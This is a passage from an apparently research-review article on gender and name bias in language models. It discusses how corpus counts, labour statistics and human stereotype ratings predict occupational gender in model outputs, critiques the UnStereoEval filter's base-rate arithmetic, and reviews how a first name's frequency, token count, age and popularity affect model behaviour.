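However, the classifier read only the users' messages in these examples, while supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce the replies. If users mostly asked about male engineers but the example replies often invented female ones, the audit would have missed it. The word counts cover the whole dataset, but they don't separate workers from other people, such as mothers and queens.

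Thaler and colleagues' data may partly explain the older model's results. Its fine-tuning text was 61% male and 39% female, which is more balanced than Dolma and could pull the model towards parity. The fine-tuning text doesn't explain individual sectors well, though. Installation and repair leaned slightly female in that text (52%), yet it was the only sector in which the fine-tuned model still gave women a smaller share than Dolma did.

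Preference training can shift a model towards women even when its data leans male. In OLMo 7B's preference data, the preferred replies leaned male by 12.8% and the rejected ones by 20.4%. The training rewards whatever distinguishes preferred replies from rejected ones, so it can favour women because the preferred replies lean less male. Thaler and colleagues suggest that this happened. If they are right, the effect of preference training should be estimated from the difference between the two sets of replies rather than from word counts in the post-training text.

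None of this is as strong evidence of causation as the BERT experiment. A comparable test would vary only the gender of workers in the example replies or the preferred replies used in post-training.

### Labour statistics as a predictor

Most companies don't publish their training text, so researchers often compare models' answers with labour statistics instead. A model learns about the workforce mainly from what people write, and people don't write about jobs in proportion to who does them. Agreement with labour statistics is therefore only indirect evidence of how closely a model's answers follow its training text.

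Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) made the largest early comparison in *Bias Out-of-the-Box*. They collected 396,000 completions from the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that had no post-training. The basic prompts were "The man works as a" and "The woman works as a", and others added an ethnicity, religion, sexuality or political affiliation, or used a first name. For 44 common jobs, they compared the share of workers who were women in the completions with the share in US data for 2019.

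They measured agreement in order with Kendall's tau. It takes every possible pair of jobs and checks whether both rankings put the same job higher:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

A tau of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship. GPT-2's tau was 0.628, so it ranked about 81% of occupation pairs in the same order as in the workforce, if there are no ties. Its shares of women were typically off by about 15 percentage points.

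This comparison can show little about how often GPT-2 writes about men rather than women overall. Kirk and colleagues used equal numbers of prompts about men and women, then rescaled the results to match the actual composition of the workforce. If GPT-2 wrote about men far more often when a prompt didn't specify gender, this procedure would remove that tendency before the comparison.

GPT-2's answers were less segregated by gender than the workforce in jobs dominated by either men or women. It overstated women's share by 8.7 points on average in jobs where fewer than 25% of workers were women, and understated it by 6.5 points where more than 75% were. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may write more about exceptions, such as a male nurse or a female plumber, than about the usual case.

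The same completions look more stereotyped than the workforce when measured by how women are distributed across jobs. In the basic prompts, GPT-2 made 14% of women waitresses and 11% nurses, while only about 4% of employed American women are nurses. The five most common jobs covered 41% of its women, compared with 17% in the labour statistics. A model can be fairly accurate about what share of nurses are women and still be badly wrong about what share of women are nurses. Most occupation tests measure only the share of workers in each occupation who are women.

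### Human stereotypes as a predictor

People's beliefs about jobs are a third possible predictor. *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes* (2020), an early test of BERT against US workforce data, concluded that the model had learned both real proportions and stereotypes. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) compared real proportions and stereotypes as predictors in ten post-trained models, including versions of GPT-4o, Gemini, Gemma and Llama that are now several generations old.

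The researchers asked each model to write the opening of a story whose main character had a given job, and to give the character's full name. Each model wrote 75 openings for each of 106 occupations. Software inferred the character's gender from the name, and its results matched human labels in 98.77% of a sample of 3,000. The measure of human stereotypes came from a 2003 study whose participants rated how strongly they associated each job with men.

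In the models' stories, at least 80% of the characters were female in 35 occupations, while at least 80% were male in only 5. Both the labour statistics and the human ratings overestimated the share of men. In the typical occupation, that share was 47.3% in the labour statistics and 56.5% in the human ratings, but less than 20% among a model's characters.

Both did well on order. The table shows four of the ten models. The last column is the share of men in the stories minus their share in the workforce, averaged over jobs, in percentage points.

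| Model | Tau with labour statistics | Tau with human ratings | Men compared with the workforce |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.664 | 0.741 | −14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.538 | 0.567 | −19.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 0.558 | 0.637 | −29.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.337 | 0.456 | −17.5 |

Models that were closer to the workforce in level did not always agree with it better in order. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B was the furthest of the ten models from the workforce in level, but its agreement in order was close to average. Gemini 1.5 Pro was closer in level than most, but had by far the weakest agreement in order.

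All ten models agreed better with the human ratings than with the labour statistics, and Chen and colleagues conclude that models reflect society's perceptions more than its actual workforce. The difference was modest. Averaged over the ten models, tau was 0.645 for the ratings and 0.564 for the statistics, so the models ordered about 82% of pairs of jobs the same way as the ratings and about 78% the same way as the statistics.

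Some of that gap may come from the data. The ratings list "writer" and "author" as separate jobs, but the labour statistics have one category for both, so they can't predict any difference between the two. But the ratings are about two decades older than the labour statistics, which makes their better performance more surprising. They may do better because people's beliefs and the training text have a common source. If people write about jobs as they imagine them, a survey of what people imagine would be a better substitute for corpus counts than a census would.

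Chen and colleagues attribute the high share of women to post-training. They support this with GPT-2 XL, an older model that had no post-training and made 82.0% of its protagonists men. This is weak evidence by itself, because GPT-2 XL also differs from GPT-4o in size and training text. The two OLMo studies are more convincing because they follow one model through its training stages.

### A direction for competence inside the models

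Post-training might remove an association from a model, or only keep it out of the answers. Fuentes and Mueller looked for evidence of the second possibility in three post-trained models. They had changed hiring answers using the model's internal estimate of expertise. This estimate is a direction, meaning a pattern in the numbers that the model computes at a middle layer, halfway between prompt and answer. The layer was 10 in Gemma-2-2B, 20 in Gemma-2-9B and 13 in Llama-3-8B.

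The model's activity along this direction changes with the user's stated occupation. Fuentes and Mueller took 100 questions from each of 20 professions and added a sentence about the user's job. In nearly all professions, a job relevant to the question moved the activity further towards "expert" than an unrelated job did. Pushing the activity towards "expert" made the answers harder to read, with longer sentences and rarer words, and pushing it the other way made them simpler.

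They then replaced the job with the user's gender, race or income. They report that the internal score differed between groups even where the difficulty of the answers did not. Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher scores than Hispanic and Asian users. But in the caption to their main chart, they report no significant differences by gender or race. This contradicts the text, so the finding is uncertain for gender and race. The evidence is stronger for income, which affected the answers as well as the score.

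The meaning of the direction is also less clear in hiring. Accepted applicants had higher expertise scores than rejected ones in the Gemma models, but the reverse was often true in Llama-3-8B, so its decisions must have depended on something else.

Fuentes and Mueller located a link between occupation and competence, whereas corpus counts measure the link between occupation and gender. They didn't count anything in the training text or examine any model before post-training, so their results can't show where the association came from or whether post-training weakened it. The results do give a reason for caution about answers that look unbiased. Schröder and colleagues found the opposite mismatch in BERT, where pronoun choices revealed associations that embedding-based scores missed, so neither a model's answers nor its internal numbers are a complete record of what it has learned.

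### How much do corpus counts explain?

Judging by OLMo 7B, corpus counts explain most of how a pretrained model ranks jobs from most to least male, and they predict how male its answers are to within about 9 percentage points. For a post-trained model, the counts still help predict which jobs will be the most male, but they can't predict how male the answers will be. In OLMo 7B, the average error tripled to 27 points after post-training and changed direction.

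None of these studies compares corpus counts, labour statistics and human ratings on the same model, so they do not show directly which of the three best predicts a model's answers. The three measures also largely agree, with nurses near one end and carpenters near the other, so any of them would seem to predict how a model orders a list with many such jobs. A fairer comparison would concentrate on jobs where the measures disagree, such as those with many women in the workforce but few in the training text.

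What a bias test result can mean depends on whether it concerns level or order. Pretraining text is enough to explain why a chatbot might treat mechanics as men more often than it does nurses, so that result is poor evidence of any broader disposition. But counts from the pretraining text don't explain well why the same chatbot might make most lawyers women, at least in the one model family where researchers have checked. On a list of mostly male jobs, strong stereotypes from the text and a strong lean towards women from post-training could cancel out, giving an average score close to zero.

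## Does the bias disappear when gendered words are taken out of the test?

Taking out the gendered words did not remove the bias in 28 language models. *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-Related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) used counts from a training corpus to find sentences whose words have little connection with either gender. Every model still gave one pronoun a clearly higher probability than the other in most of these sentences.

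They reasoned that if a model's preferences come from the gendered words in a sentence, a sentence without such words should produce no preference. But "he" is more common than "she" in most text, whatever the other words are, and a model can learn that too. Their filter leaves this training-data association in place.

### How the filter works

Belem and colleagues call their method UnStereoEval. Its counts come from the Pile, a large public text collection used to train several of the 28 models. The paper that introduced the collection, *The Pile* (2021), had already listed the adjectives and adverbs whose rates of appearing in a sentence with "he" and with "she" differ most, but UnStereoEval needs a score for as many words as possible, including neutral ones.

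To get it, Belem and colleagues dropped very common function words, moved a ten-word window across the whole corpus and counted which words shared a window. From these counts they calculated the PMI of each word $w$ with each pronoun $g$:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w,g) = \log\frac{P(w,g)}{P(w)\,P(g)}.$$

A PMI of zero means that the word and the pronoun meet exactly as often as chance would give. The word's gender score is the difference between its two PMIs:

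$$\delta(w) = \mathrm{PMI}(w,\text{she}) - \mathrm{PMI}(w,\text{he}).$$

Suppose "she" appears in 1% of all windows but 3% of those containing "nurse", while "he" appears in 2% of all windows but 1% of those containing "nurse". Near "nurse", "she" is three times as common as usual and "he" is half as common. Their PMIs, in natural logarithms, are 1.10 and −0.69, and the score for "nurse" is the difference, 1.79. Words with positive scores lean female, and words with negative scores lean male.

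Belem and colleagues score each sentence by its most gendered word, the one whose score is furthest from zero in either direction. They keep the sentence only if that score is within a chosen threshold, so one strongly gendered word, such as "nurse", is enough to exclude it.

They applied the filter to sentence pairs from WinoBias and Winogender. WinoBias shrank from 1,586 pairs to 675 at a threshold of 0.8 and to 409 at 0.65. Winogender shrank from 240 pairs to 107 at 0.65. Large losses are unsurprising because the designers of both tests chose jobs for their links with gender.

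### Writing new sentences without gendered words

Because so few pairs remained, Belem and colleagues also generated new ones. They picked 500 seed words at random from about 21,700 that scored between −0.263 and 0.263. The range includes common words such as "time" and "work" and rare ones such as "euphorically". At its edges, "dormitory" leans slightly female and "decision" slightly male.

For each seed word, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 OpenAI model, to write five sentences with "she" and five with "he" while avoiding stereotypes. They did this three times, limiting the sentences to 5, 10 and 20 words. They then made a second version of each sentence with the other pronoun, asked the same model whether each version was likely or unlikely, and dropped the pair if it judged either one unlikely. Finally, they applied the threshold, which at 0.65 left about 3,700 of the 4,404 pairs in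 the shortest set. In one of the new pairs, 22 of the 28 models preferred "We appreciate that he's here" to the version with "she".

Six computer science researchers read 100 items from each new set and judged 97% of them neutral on average. The corpus counts alone would not have achieved this. "Brad is known for his creativity" and a sentence about a man called John passed even a threshold of 0.5, and only the check for unlikely sentences removed them. Belem and colleagues suggest that scores based on a single form of each pronoun can miss such links between names and gender. The scores also cover only 46% of the English vocabulary that the team extracted from the Pile. A filter of this kind therefore can't guarantee that a test with names is free of gender associations.

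### What the 28 models preferred

A pair counts as neutral if the model makes neither version more than 1.65 times as probable as the other. This tolerance is 0.217 on a base-10 logarithmic scale. A second measure, here called the lean, shows direction by taking the percentage of pairs in which the "she" version is clearly more probable and subtracting the percentage in which the "he" version is.

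The models date from 2021 to early 2024. The table shows six of them at a threshold of 0.65, with negative leans towards "he".

| Model | Neutral, short new sentences (%) | Lean, short new sentences | Neutral, WinoBias (%) | Lean, WinoBias | Lean, Winogender |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-J-6B | 40.8 | +11.8 | 20.5 | −54.5 | −46.7 |
| Llama-2 70B | 38.3 | −26.6 | 14.4 | −69.4 | −37.4 |
| Pythia 12B | 32.0 | +19.4 | 20.3 | −59.7 | −45.8 |
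| Mixtral 8x7B | 21.1 | −50.8 | 20.5 | −65.8 | −50.5 |
| OLMo-7B | 17.4 | +45.9 | 15.9 | −72.4 | −56.1 |
| MPT 30B | 9.0 | +55.6 | 14.2 | −73.6 | −51.4 |

Belem and colleagues report in summary that models behaved fairly on only 9% to 41% of stereotype-free sentences. That range applies to the short new sentences. The range was 5% to 31% on the filtered WinoBias and 3% to 44% on the filtered Winogender.

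Filtering changed these figures little. Between the full WinoBias and the version filtered at 0.65, the neutral share moved by less than 7 points in every model, and in some it fell. The change on Winogender reached 11.8 points, but only 107 pairs were left, so each pair accounts for almost a point. The change on the short new sentences was at most 1.3 points, which is weak evidence because those sentences started from neutral words and the filter removed only 16% of them.

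All 28 models leaned towards "he" by at least 48 points on the filtered WinoBias. On the filtered Winogender, 24 leaned that way by more than 40 points and the other four by 30 to 37. Belem and colleagues conclude that bias does not come only from gender-related words in the sentence.

On WinoBias, the lean towards "he" grew after filtering in all 28 models, which looks odd if the filter works as intended. In Llama-2 70B it rose from 56 to 69 points. The mix of jobs may explain this. The full test balances male-typed and female-typed occupations. The median occupation had a word score of −0.23, slightly on the male side, while the highest score was 1.44, far on the female side. If most of the jobs above the threshold were female-typed, the filter kept more sentences about carpenters than about secretaries. Belem and colleagues do not report which jobs remained, so this is only a possibility,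 but anyone who filters a balanced test needs to check its balance again afterwards.

### What a word score of zero means

The filter has a more basic problem in its arithmetic. The probability that a word and a pronoun appear together, divided by the word's own probability, is the probability of the pronoun near that word. Each PMI is therefore the logarithm of $P(g \mid w)/P(g)$, and the word score becomes

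$$\delta(w) = \log\frac{P(\text{she}\mid w)}{P(\text{he}\mid w)} - \log\frac{P(\text{she})}{P(\text{he})}.$$

The first term compares how often "she" and "he" appear near the word, and the second compares how often they appear in the whole corpus. A score of zero means that the two ratios are equal, so if "he" is twice as common as "she" overall, it is also twice as common near a word that scores zero.

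AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024), a plain-language account of the study, explains that the chosen words should not appear more often with one pronoun than with the other. PMI can't ensure this because it is designed to remove base rates. The test then brings them back by requiring the model to assign about equal probability to both versions of the sentence.

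If "he" is twice as common as "she" in the training text, a model that matches the text's word frequencies perfectly and has no other preference will make the male version of a neutral sentence twice as probable. The base-10 logarithm of 2 is 0.301, which is above the tolerance of 0.217, so the model would count as skewed on every pair, with a neutral share of 0% and a lean of −100.

The real imbalance in the Pile is larger. *MISGENDERED* (2023), a study of how models handle pronouns, gives counts for three training corpora, from which the verdict on a perfect copier follows:

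| Corpus | "He" (millions) | "She" (millions) | Ratio | Base-10 logarithm | Verdict at 0.217 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| C4 | 552.7 | 348.0 | 1.59 | 0.201 | Neutral |
| The Pile | 161.9 | 68.0 | 2.38 | 0.377 | Skewed |
| OpenWebText | 15.8 | 5.5 | 2.87 | 0.458 | Skewed |

Two models could thus match their training text equally well and get opposite verdicts, because one was trained on C4 and the other on the Pile. Other corpora also fall on both sides of the tolerance. In the business filings of *BeanCounter* (2024), male pronouns appear in 1.63 times as many documents as female ones, which is just inside it. *ROBBIE* (2023) gives a ratio of 3.78 for text from the technology forum Hacker News, which is outside it. These ratios only roughly indicate what a model would do in a particular sentence, since pronouns are not equally common in every position or kind of text. They still show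 that the tolerance is about the same size as an ordinary ratio of male to female pronouns.

In their appendix, Belem and colleagues report that 66% of the words in the Pile appear near "he" at least once, compared with 44% near "she". They also try other pairs, such as "queen" and "king", in place of the pronouns, but they don't adjust the expected probabilities for how common the pronouns are. They suggest that the models' behaviour may not be a simple effect of the pretraining data, but a difference in the pronouns' base rates would be a simple effect of that data.

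The filter also lets small associations add up. Suppose each word in a sentence depends on the pronoun but not on the other words. The logarithm of the ratio between the two versions is then

$$\log\frac{P(s_{\text{she}})}{P(s_{\text{he}})} = \log\frac{P(\text{she})}{P(\text{he})} + \sum_i \delta(w_i).$$

The threshold limits each term in the sum but not the total. With scores in natural logarithms, five words that score −0.2 each would pass easily, but together they would make the male version 2.7 times as probable, even before counting the base rate. This is only an approximation, because real words depend on one another. The cumulative effect matters more for the longer sentences, which have room for more slightly gendered words.

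A tester could correct for the base rate simply by subtracting $\log[P(\text{she})/P(\text{he})]$ from each result before applying the tolerance. Whether they should depends on the behaviour being tested. If the test is meant to show whether a model assumes that an unspecified person is a man, the base rate is part of the cause and belongs in the score. *BeanCounter* mentions this kind of male default as a possible result of training on text with more male pronouns. The base rate is a confound if the question is whether models have a preference beyond what their text would give them, which is what Belem and colleagues set out to learn.

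### What the base rate can't explain

A male base rate would make models lean towards "he" on every test. All 28 models did so on the filtered versions of WinoBias and Winogender, so the base rate could account for much of the result there. But on the short new sentences, 11 of the 28 leaned towards "she".

OLMo-7B clearly preferred "she" in 64% of those pairs and "he" in 18%. For MPT 30B, the figures were 73% and 18%. Most occupations in OLMo's training corpus, Dolma, appear more often with male words, so an excess of "she" in the text is unlikely to explain OLMo's preference.

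The Pythia models' results are even harder to explain this way, because the models were all trained on the Pile. On the short sentences, the 1.4-billion-parameter model leaned towards "he" by 61 points and the 2.8-billion-parameter model leaned towards "she" by 52. A second version of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, trained on the Pile with duplicate documents removed, leaned towards "she" by 56 points. Removing duplicates changes the ratio of "he" to "she" somewhat, but it would have to reverse that ratio to explain a swing of 117 points.

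Sentence length could also change the direction of the bias. Although its training text was the same each time, Mistral-7B leaned towards "he" by 35 points on the shortest sentences and by 12 on the medium-length ones, but towards "she" by 7 on the longest.

Some of the preferences are also too large for base rates to explain. Belem and colleagues raised the tolerance from 0 to 6 on a logarithmic scale and measured the area under the curve of neutral shares. Subtracting that area from 6 gives the average size of a model's preference, with anything above 6 counted as 6. For MPT 30B on the filtered short sentences, the average is 4.28. They describe the scale as base 10, which would make one version about 19,000 times as probable as the other. But they also use a cut-off of 0.5 for the tolerance of 1.65, which is correct only in natural logarithms, and the factor would then be about 70. Either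 factor is far more than a base rate of 2 or 3 could produce. The choice of logarithm matters more for GPT-J-6B, whose average of 0.81 is a factor of 6.5 in base 10 but only 2.2 in natural logarithms, about what the Pile's base rate would give.

The position of the pronoun may partly explain why models disagree on the new sentences but agree on the older ones. In the typical short sentence, the pronoun is the first word, so its probability depends on how the model handles the beginning of a text. In WinoBias and Winogender, the pronoun typically comes after eight or nine other words. If models differ in how they treat the first word, that would produce this pattern. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would be easy to do so by putting the same neutral opening before every sentence.

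Together, these results support the claim that gendered words are not the only source of the models' preferences. They give much less support to the idea that the remaining preferences reflect a general bias against one gender, because such a bias should not reverse when the sentences get longer or when the developers remove duplicate documents.

### Replacing the job with "someone"

Another way to remove an occupation's associations is to delete the occupation. Sabir and Sharma (2025), in *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, built sentences such as "The chef mentioned that the recipe was crafted by", in which the model must choose between "him" and "her" as the last word. A second version of each sentence replaces the occupation with "Someone" and keeps everything else the same. The dataset has 837 distinct sentences, which ChatGPT drafted and three people corrected.

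Replacing the occupation with "someone" shifted both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J-6B from slightly favoring "him" to favoring "her". GPT-2 XL went from 51% "him" and 48% "her" to 40% and 60%, and GPT-J-6B went from 53% "him" to 41%. Sabir and Sharma take this as a sign that occupations are the main source of gender bias in these sentences, and that nouns and verbs also contribute.

The shift is better evidence than the change of direction. English uses "her" in both "by her" and "by her grandmother", but the male forms differ, as in "by him" and "by his grandfather". The probability a model gives to "her" after "by" therefore includes phrases like "her grandmother". This inflates the share for "her" in both versions of the sentence, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but it makes a 50% share a poor definition of neutral. The drop of 11 or 12 points shows that the occupations, taken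 together, pulled these two models towards men. It is uncertain whether the models would lean towards women without any occupation.

The replacement word has its own gender associations. When Sabir and Sharma used "person" instead of "someone", GPT-J-6B's share for "him" rose to 65%, higher than with the occupations. So removing the occupation moved the model towards women or men, depending on which supposedly neutral word replaced it. They cite earlier work that found "person" closer to words for men than to words for women in models of word meaning.

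Their results on WinoBias look different, with GPT-2 XL favouring men by 77% to 22%. But there they replaced only the other person in the sentence and kept the job the pronoun refers to. "The developer argued with the designer" became "The person argued with the designer", with the pronoun still referring to the designer. Using "someone" instead of "person" gave a similar result. This version of the test therefore can't show what happens when the relevant occupation is removed.

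### Tests on newer models

UnStereoEval tested models that are now several generations old, and no one appears to have published a repeat on current ones. The base-rate argument may also work differently for a chatbot. In the supervised fine-tuning data for OLMo 3, for example, Gadhia and colleagues counted more female words than male ones. A post-trained model has learned from two sets of text whose base rates can favor opposite genders, and it isn't obvious which base rate a tester should subtract.

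A later study of German, *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), has models describe a person from prompts with and without a stereotype. When the prompt contained a stereotype, all the models matched it more often than not. When a model favoured one gender overall, its descriptions of the rarer gender were more often stereotypical. A general preference could produce this pattern by itself. If a model describes almost everyone as a man, the few women it describes will come mostly from the prompts that suggest a woman most strongly. A tester who looked only at those women would conclude that the model stereotypes women unusually strongly.

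The clearest recent remedy is to compare two differences instead of one. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (Stepanova, Titov and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability Llama-3.1-8B assigned to "are good at math" after "Boys" and after "Girls". The average log-probability per token was −3.15 for boys and −2.82 for girls, so the model appeared to be biased in favour of girls. For "are bad at math", the averages were −3.26 and −2.78, so the model also appeared to associate girls with being bad at mathematics.

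Both results can't be stereotypes about ability. Stepanova and colleagues subtract the second difference from the first:

$$(-3.15 + 2.82) - (-3.26 + 2.78) = -0.33 + 0.48 = +0.15.$$

Anything that makes both phrases more probable after "Girls" appears in both differences, so it cancels out. This leaves a small link between boys and being good at mathematics, the opposite of what the first comparison suggested. Across four languages and nine models, some pretrained and some post-trained, 17% to 30% of the stereotypes tested showed this kind of contradiction.

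The same subtraction would remove the base rates of "he" and "she" from a pronoun test without needing corpus counts. It would also remove any general preference for one gender, so it can't replace UnStereoEval for a tester who is looking for that preference. It suits questions about a particular link, such as the one between boys and mathematics, but the results still depend on the wording. When Stepanova and colleagues randomly split the paraphrases of each stereotype into two halves and ranked the stereotypes by strength using each half, the two rankings correlated at only about 0.6 to 0.7.

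## What does a first name signal to a model besides gender and ethnicity?

A first name also suggests a person's age, social class and place of birth. It has a frequency in text and a token count, the number of pieces a model's tokenizer splits it into. Most of these properties differ between ethnic groups or between men and women, so a name-swap test that changes Emily to Lakisha changes several of them at once. There is some evidence that a name's popularity and the age it suggests affect models' answers. The evidence on token count conflicts, and the evidence on social class comes mostly from people's judgements of names, not from models' decisions.

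| Signal | How researchers measure it | Why it can differ between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Counts in text, or in birth and voter records | Smaller groups have fewer members, and writers mention men more often |
| Token count | The model's own tokenizer | Tokenizers keep common strings whole and split rare ones |
| Familiarity | People's ratings | People meet the majority's names more often |
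| Ease of reading | People's ratings of how easy a name is to pronounce | Spelling traditions differ |
| Social class | Mothers' education in birth records, or people's guesses | Parents' education affects the names they choose |
| Age | The decade in which a name was popular | Naming fashions change at different times |
| Foreign birth | People's guesses | Some names are also common abroad |
| Famous bearers | The surname or facts a model supplies for a first name | Text covers famous people from some groups more than others |

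### How common the name is

If one group's names are rarer in the training text, a bias measure can show a preference against that group even when nobody wrote anything negative about it. van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, demonstrated this with the word embedding association test (WEAT). It measures whether the embeddings of pleasant words lie closer to those of White names or Black names. For each word $w$, with $W$ the set of White names and $B$ the set of Black names, it calculates

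$$s(w) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in W}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b),$$

where the cosine is higher the more closely two embeddings point in the same direction. The test adds up $s(w)$ over pleasant words and subtracts the total for unpleasant words. A positive result counts as anti-Black bias.

van Loon and colleagues applied the test to tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained one baseline model on tweets from all the areas, then continued training it separately on 500,000 tweets from each. Finally, they compared each area's WEAT score with five measures of racial attitudes or segregation. The table gives the strength of each relationship, first alone and then after they adjusted for the share of Black residents or for how often Black names appeared relative to White ones.

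| Measure | No adjustment | Adjusted for Black residents | Adjusted for name frequency |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Implicit bias | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Self-reported bias | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Racial resentment | −0.19 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −0.23 | −0.12 | −0.08 |
| Residential segregation | −0.19 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

All five relationships were statistically significant before adjusting for name frequency, but three had the wrong sign. For example, areas with more racial resentment appeared to have less biased tweets. None was significant after the adjustment.

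Van Loon and colleagues' explanation is that people use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to group words of similar frequency. Where few Black people live, tweets rarely contain Black names, so these names end up nearer to the negative words. This account is convincing for the first four measures, whose coefficients fell by more than half. It is weaker for segregation, where name frequency reduced the coefficient no more than the share of Black residents did.

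These embeddings give each word one fixed list of numbers, whereas a chatbot computes a new list for each context. However, van Loon and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wolfe and Caliskan, which found that measured bias against minority names correlated strongly with how often the names appeared in the training text.

### How many tokens the name has

A name's token count depends partly on its frequency, because tokenizers are more likely to keep a string whole if it is common in the text used to build them. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) give the example of a tokenizer that may keep "Emily" as one token but split "Emilee" into "Emi" and "lee". They ran 497,583 first names from Florida's voter register through the tokenizers of 12 language models. Only 23,095 names were a single token in at least one tokenizer, and 4,052 were a single token in all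 12.

Among 7,469 of the more common names with a clear link to a gender and an ethnic group, 49.8% of men's names and 25.7% of women's names were a single token in at least one tokenizer. The share was 47.2% for White names, 46.4% for Asian names and 17.6% for Black names. It was highest for White men's names, at 64.8%, and lowest for Black women's names, at 12.1%.

These differences could produce a group gap by themselves. Suppose a model gives single-token names $b$ extra points and pays no attention to ethnicity or gender. If a tester draws names at random from two groups, and shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of their names are single tokens, the expected gap is

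$$b\,(p_1 - p_2).$$

If the bonus were 2 points, an invented figure, the shares for White men and Black women would give a gap of $2 \times (0.648 - 0.121) \approx 1.05$ points.

Nayeem and Rafiei found that, after adjusting for a name's length and number of bearers, the odds of being a single token were still 3.36 times as high for men's names as for women's, and 0.42 times as high for Black names as for White names. But they counted bearers among voters, which doesn't directly measure how often a name appears in text. Writers mention men more than women, so a man's name may appear more often than a woman's name with the same number of bearers. This difference in frequency could explain part of the remaining gender gap.

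### Does token count change what a model does?

In *Nichelle and Nancy*, An and Rudinger (2023) ran the first detailed test of whether a name's token count and demographic group affect models separately. They selected 686 names, with up to 30 for each combination of ethnicity, gender and token count. Their questions came from Social IQa, a multiple-choice test about everyday social situations, and the characters' names should not affect the answers.

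They added wrong answers containing particular words and recorded how often the model chose them over the right answer. For Nichelle, the model chose 183 of the 5,457 wrong answers containing "violent", a success rate of about 3.4%. Repeating this for 736 words gave each name a profile of 736 success rates, which shows how readily the model accepts each word about a person with that name.

To compare two groups of names, the researchers averaged three randomly chosen profiles from each group and assigned every name to the group whose average was closer. If the model treated both groups alike, about half of these assignments would be correct. The researchers checked each result against 10,000 random regroupings of the same names.

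BERT's accuracy in telling groups of names apart was close to 100% for almost all pairs of groups. It separated Black women's names from White women's names perfectly even when every name was a single token, so token count can't explain that difference. It also separated names from the same demographic group that had different token counts. One exception was that it could not tell Asian men's names from Asian women's names when all were single tokens. RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave similar but weaker results.

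An and Rudinger then tried to remove the differences by rebalancing the names in the data used to fine-tune BERT. They copied each training question with other names, so that every ethnicity, gender and token count appeared equally often. This made the training set 16 times as large, but the groups remained easy to tell apart. They conclude that the model acquired most of the differences in pretraining.

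This is strong evidence that BERT's behaviour differs between the groups, but not that the differences are large or harmful. Even a tiny difference would give 100% accuracy if it were the same for every name. An and Rudinger held token count constant when they compared ethnic groups, but they did not sort the names by frequency. Single-token names are usually more common, so frequency could explain some of the apparent effect of token count.

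Nayeem and Rafiei addressed that weakness by pairing names. In each of their 200 pairs, one name is a single token in Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-3B, and all three models split the other into two or three tokens. The two names share an ethnic group and gender, and are similar in length, in the number of voters who have them, and in how strongly they are associated with the group. They used half the pairs to set up their measure and the other half to test it.

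Their measure, NameTrace, reads the model's probabilities for a set of adjectives partway through its computation, before it produces an answer. For a fellowship application, "excellent" has a weight of +5.00, "promising" +0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. The score for a name $n$ is the weighted sum

$$S(n) = \sum_a P(a \mid n)\,w_a.$$

Averaged over the three models, single-token names scored 0.131 higher for a fellowship, 0.072 higher for hiring and 0.051 higher for a loan. They also scored 0.059 higher in a medical assessment, where the positive weights go to words such as "worried" and "ill". These differences are small: the fellowship gap is equivalent to moving 1.6 percentage points of probability from "lacking" to "excellent".

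The averages also hide how much the models differ. Qwen's gaps ranged from 0.154 to 0.366 and Llama's from 0.002 to 0.026, so Qwen's smallest gap was about six times Llama's largest. Ministral's gap was close to zero for fellowships and negative for loans.

More importantly for bias tests, the advantage often did not last until the answer. At the models' final layer, the fellowship gap shrank, and the gaps for hiring and medical assessment changed sign. Nayeem and Rafiei also showed that pushing a name's internal representation towards or away from "competent" changed the model's later choice between two options. This shows that the representation can affect decisions, but not that token count normally changes it enough to do so. They say they have not isolated token count as a cause, because they could not see how often each name appeared in the models' pretraining text.

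Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, found no visible effect of a name's token count on how often models chose it. They gave five small open models a sentence with a blank, such as "_ is filling out taxes for 2025", and asked which of two names fitted better. When they ranked the names by how often the models chose them, the average token count was about the same throughout the ranking.

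This is direct evidence about answers, but only for common names. Bhetwal and colleagues drew their names from the 500 most popular for each gender in the 1980s and the 2010s. Few of these would be rare enough for a tokenizer to split into many pieces, so the test had little chance of finding an effect of high token counts. The three studies together suggest that token count affects how some models process a name, but none shows that it explains a difference in hiring decisions.

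### Age and popularity

The same experiment gives better evidence for two other signals. Bhetwal and colleagues fitted a statistical model to 300,000 answers to estimate how much each property of a name raised the odds that the language models would choose it. The numbers below are their coefficients averaged across the five language models, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means no effect.

| Property of the name | Average coefficient | Range across models |
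|---|---:|---:|
| Male | −0.51 | −0.79 to −0.25 |
| More popular in the 1980s | +0.32 | −0.07 to +0.64 |
| More popular overall | +0.30 | +0.03 to +0.58 |
| White | +0.08 | −0.06 to +0.19 |

A coefficient of 0.30 multiplies the odds by about 1.35, and one of 0.08 by about 1.08. The coefficients are only roughly comparable, because gender was binary in this study while popularity varied by degree. Still, age and popularity seem to have mattered more than ethnicity. Bhetwal and colleagues write that all the models leaned towards White names, but two of the models' five coefficients are slightly negative.

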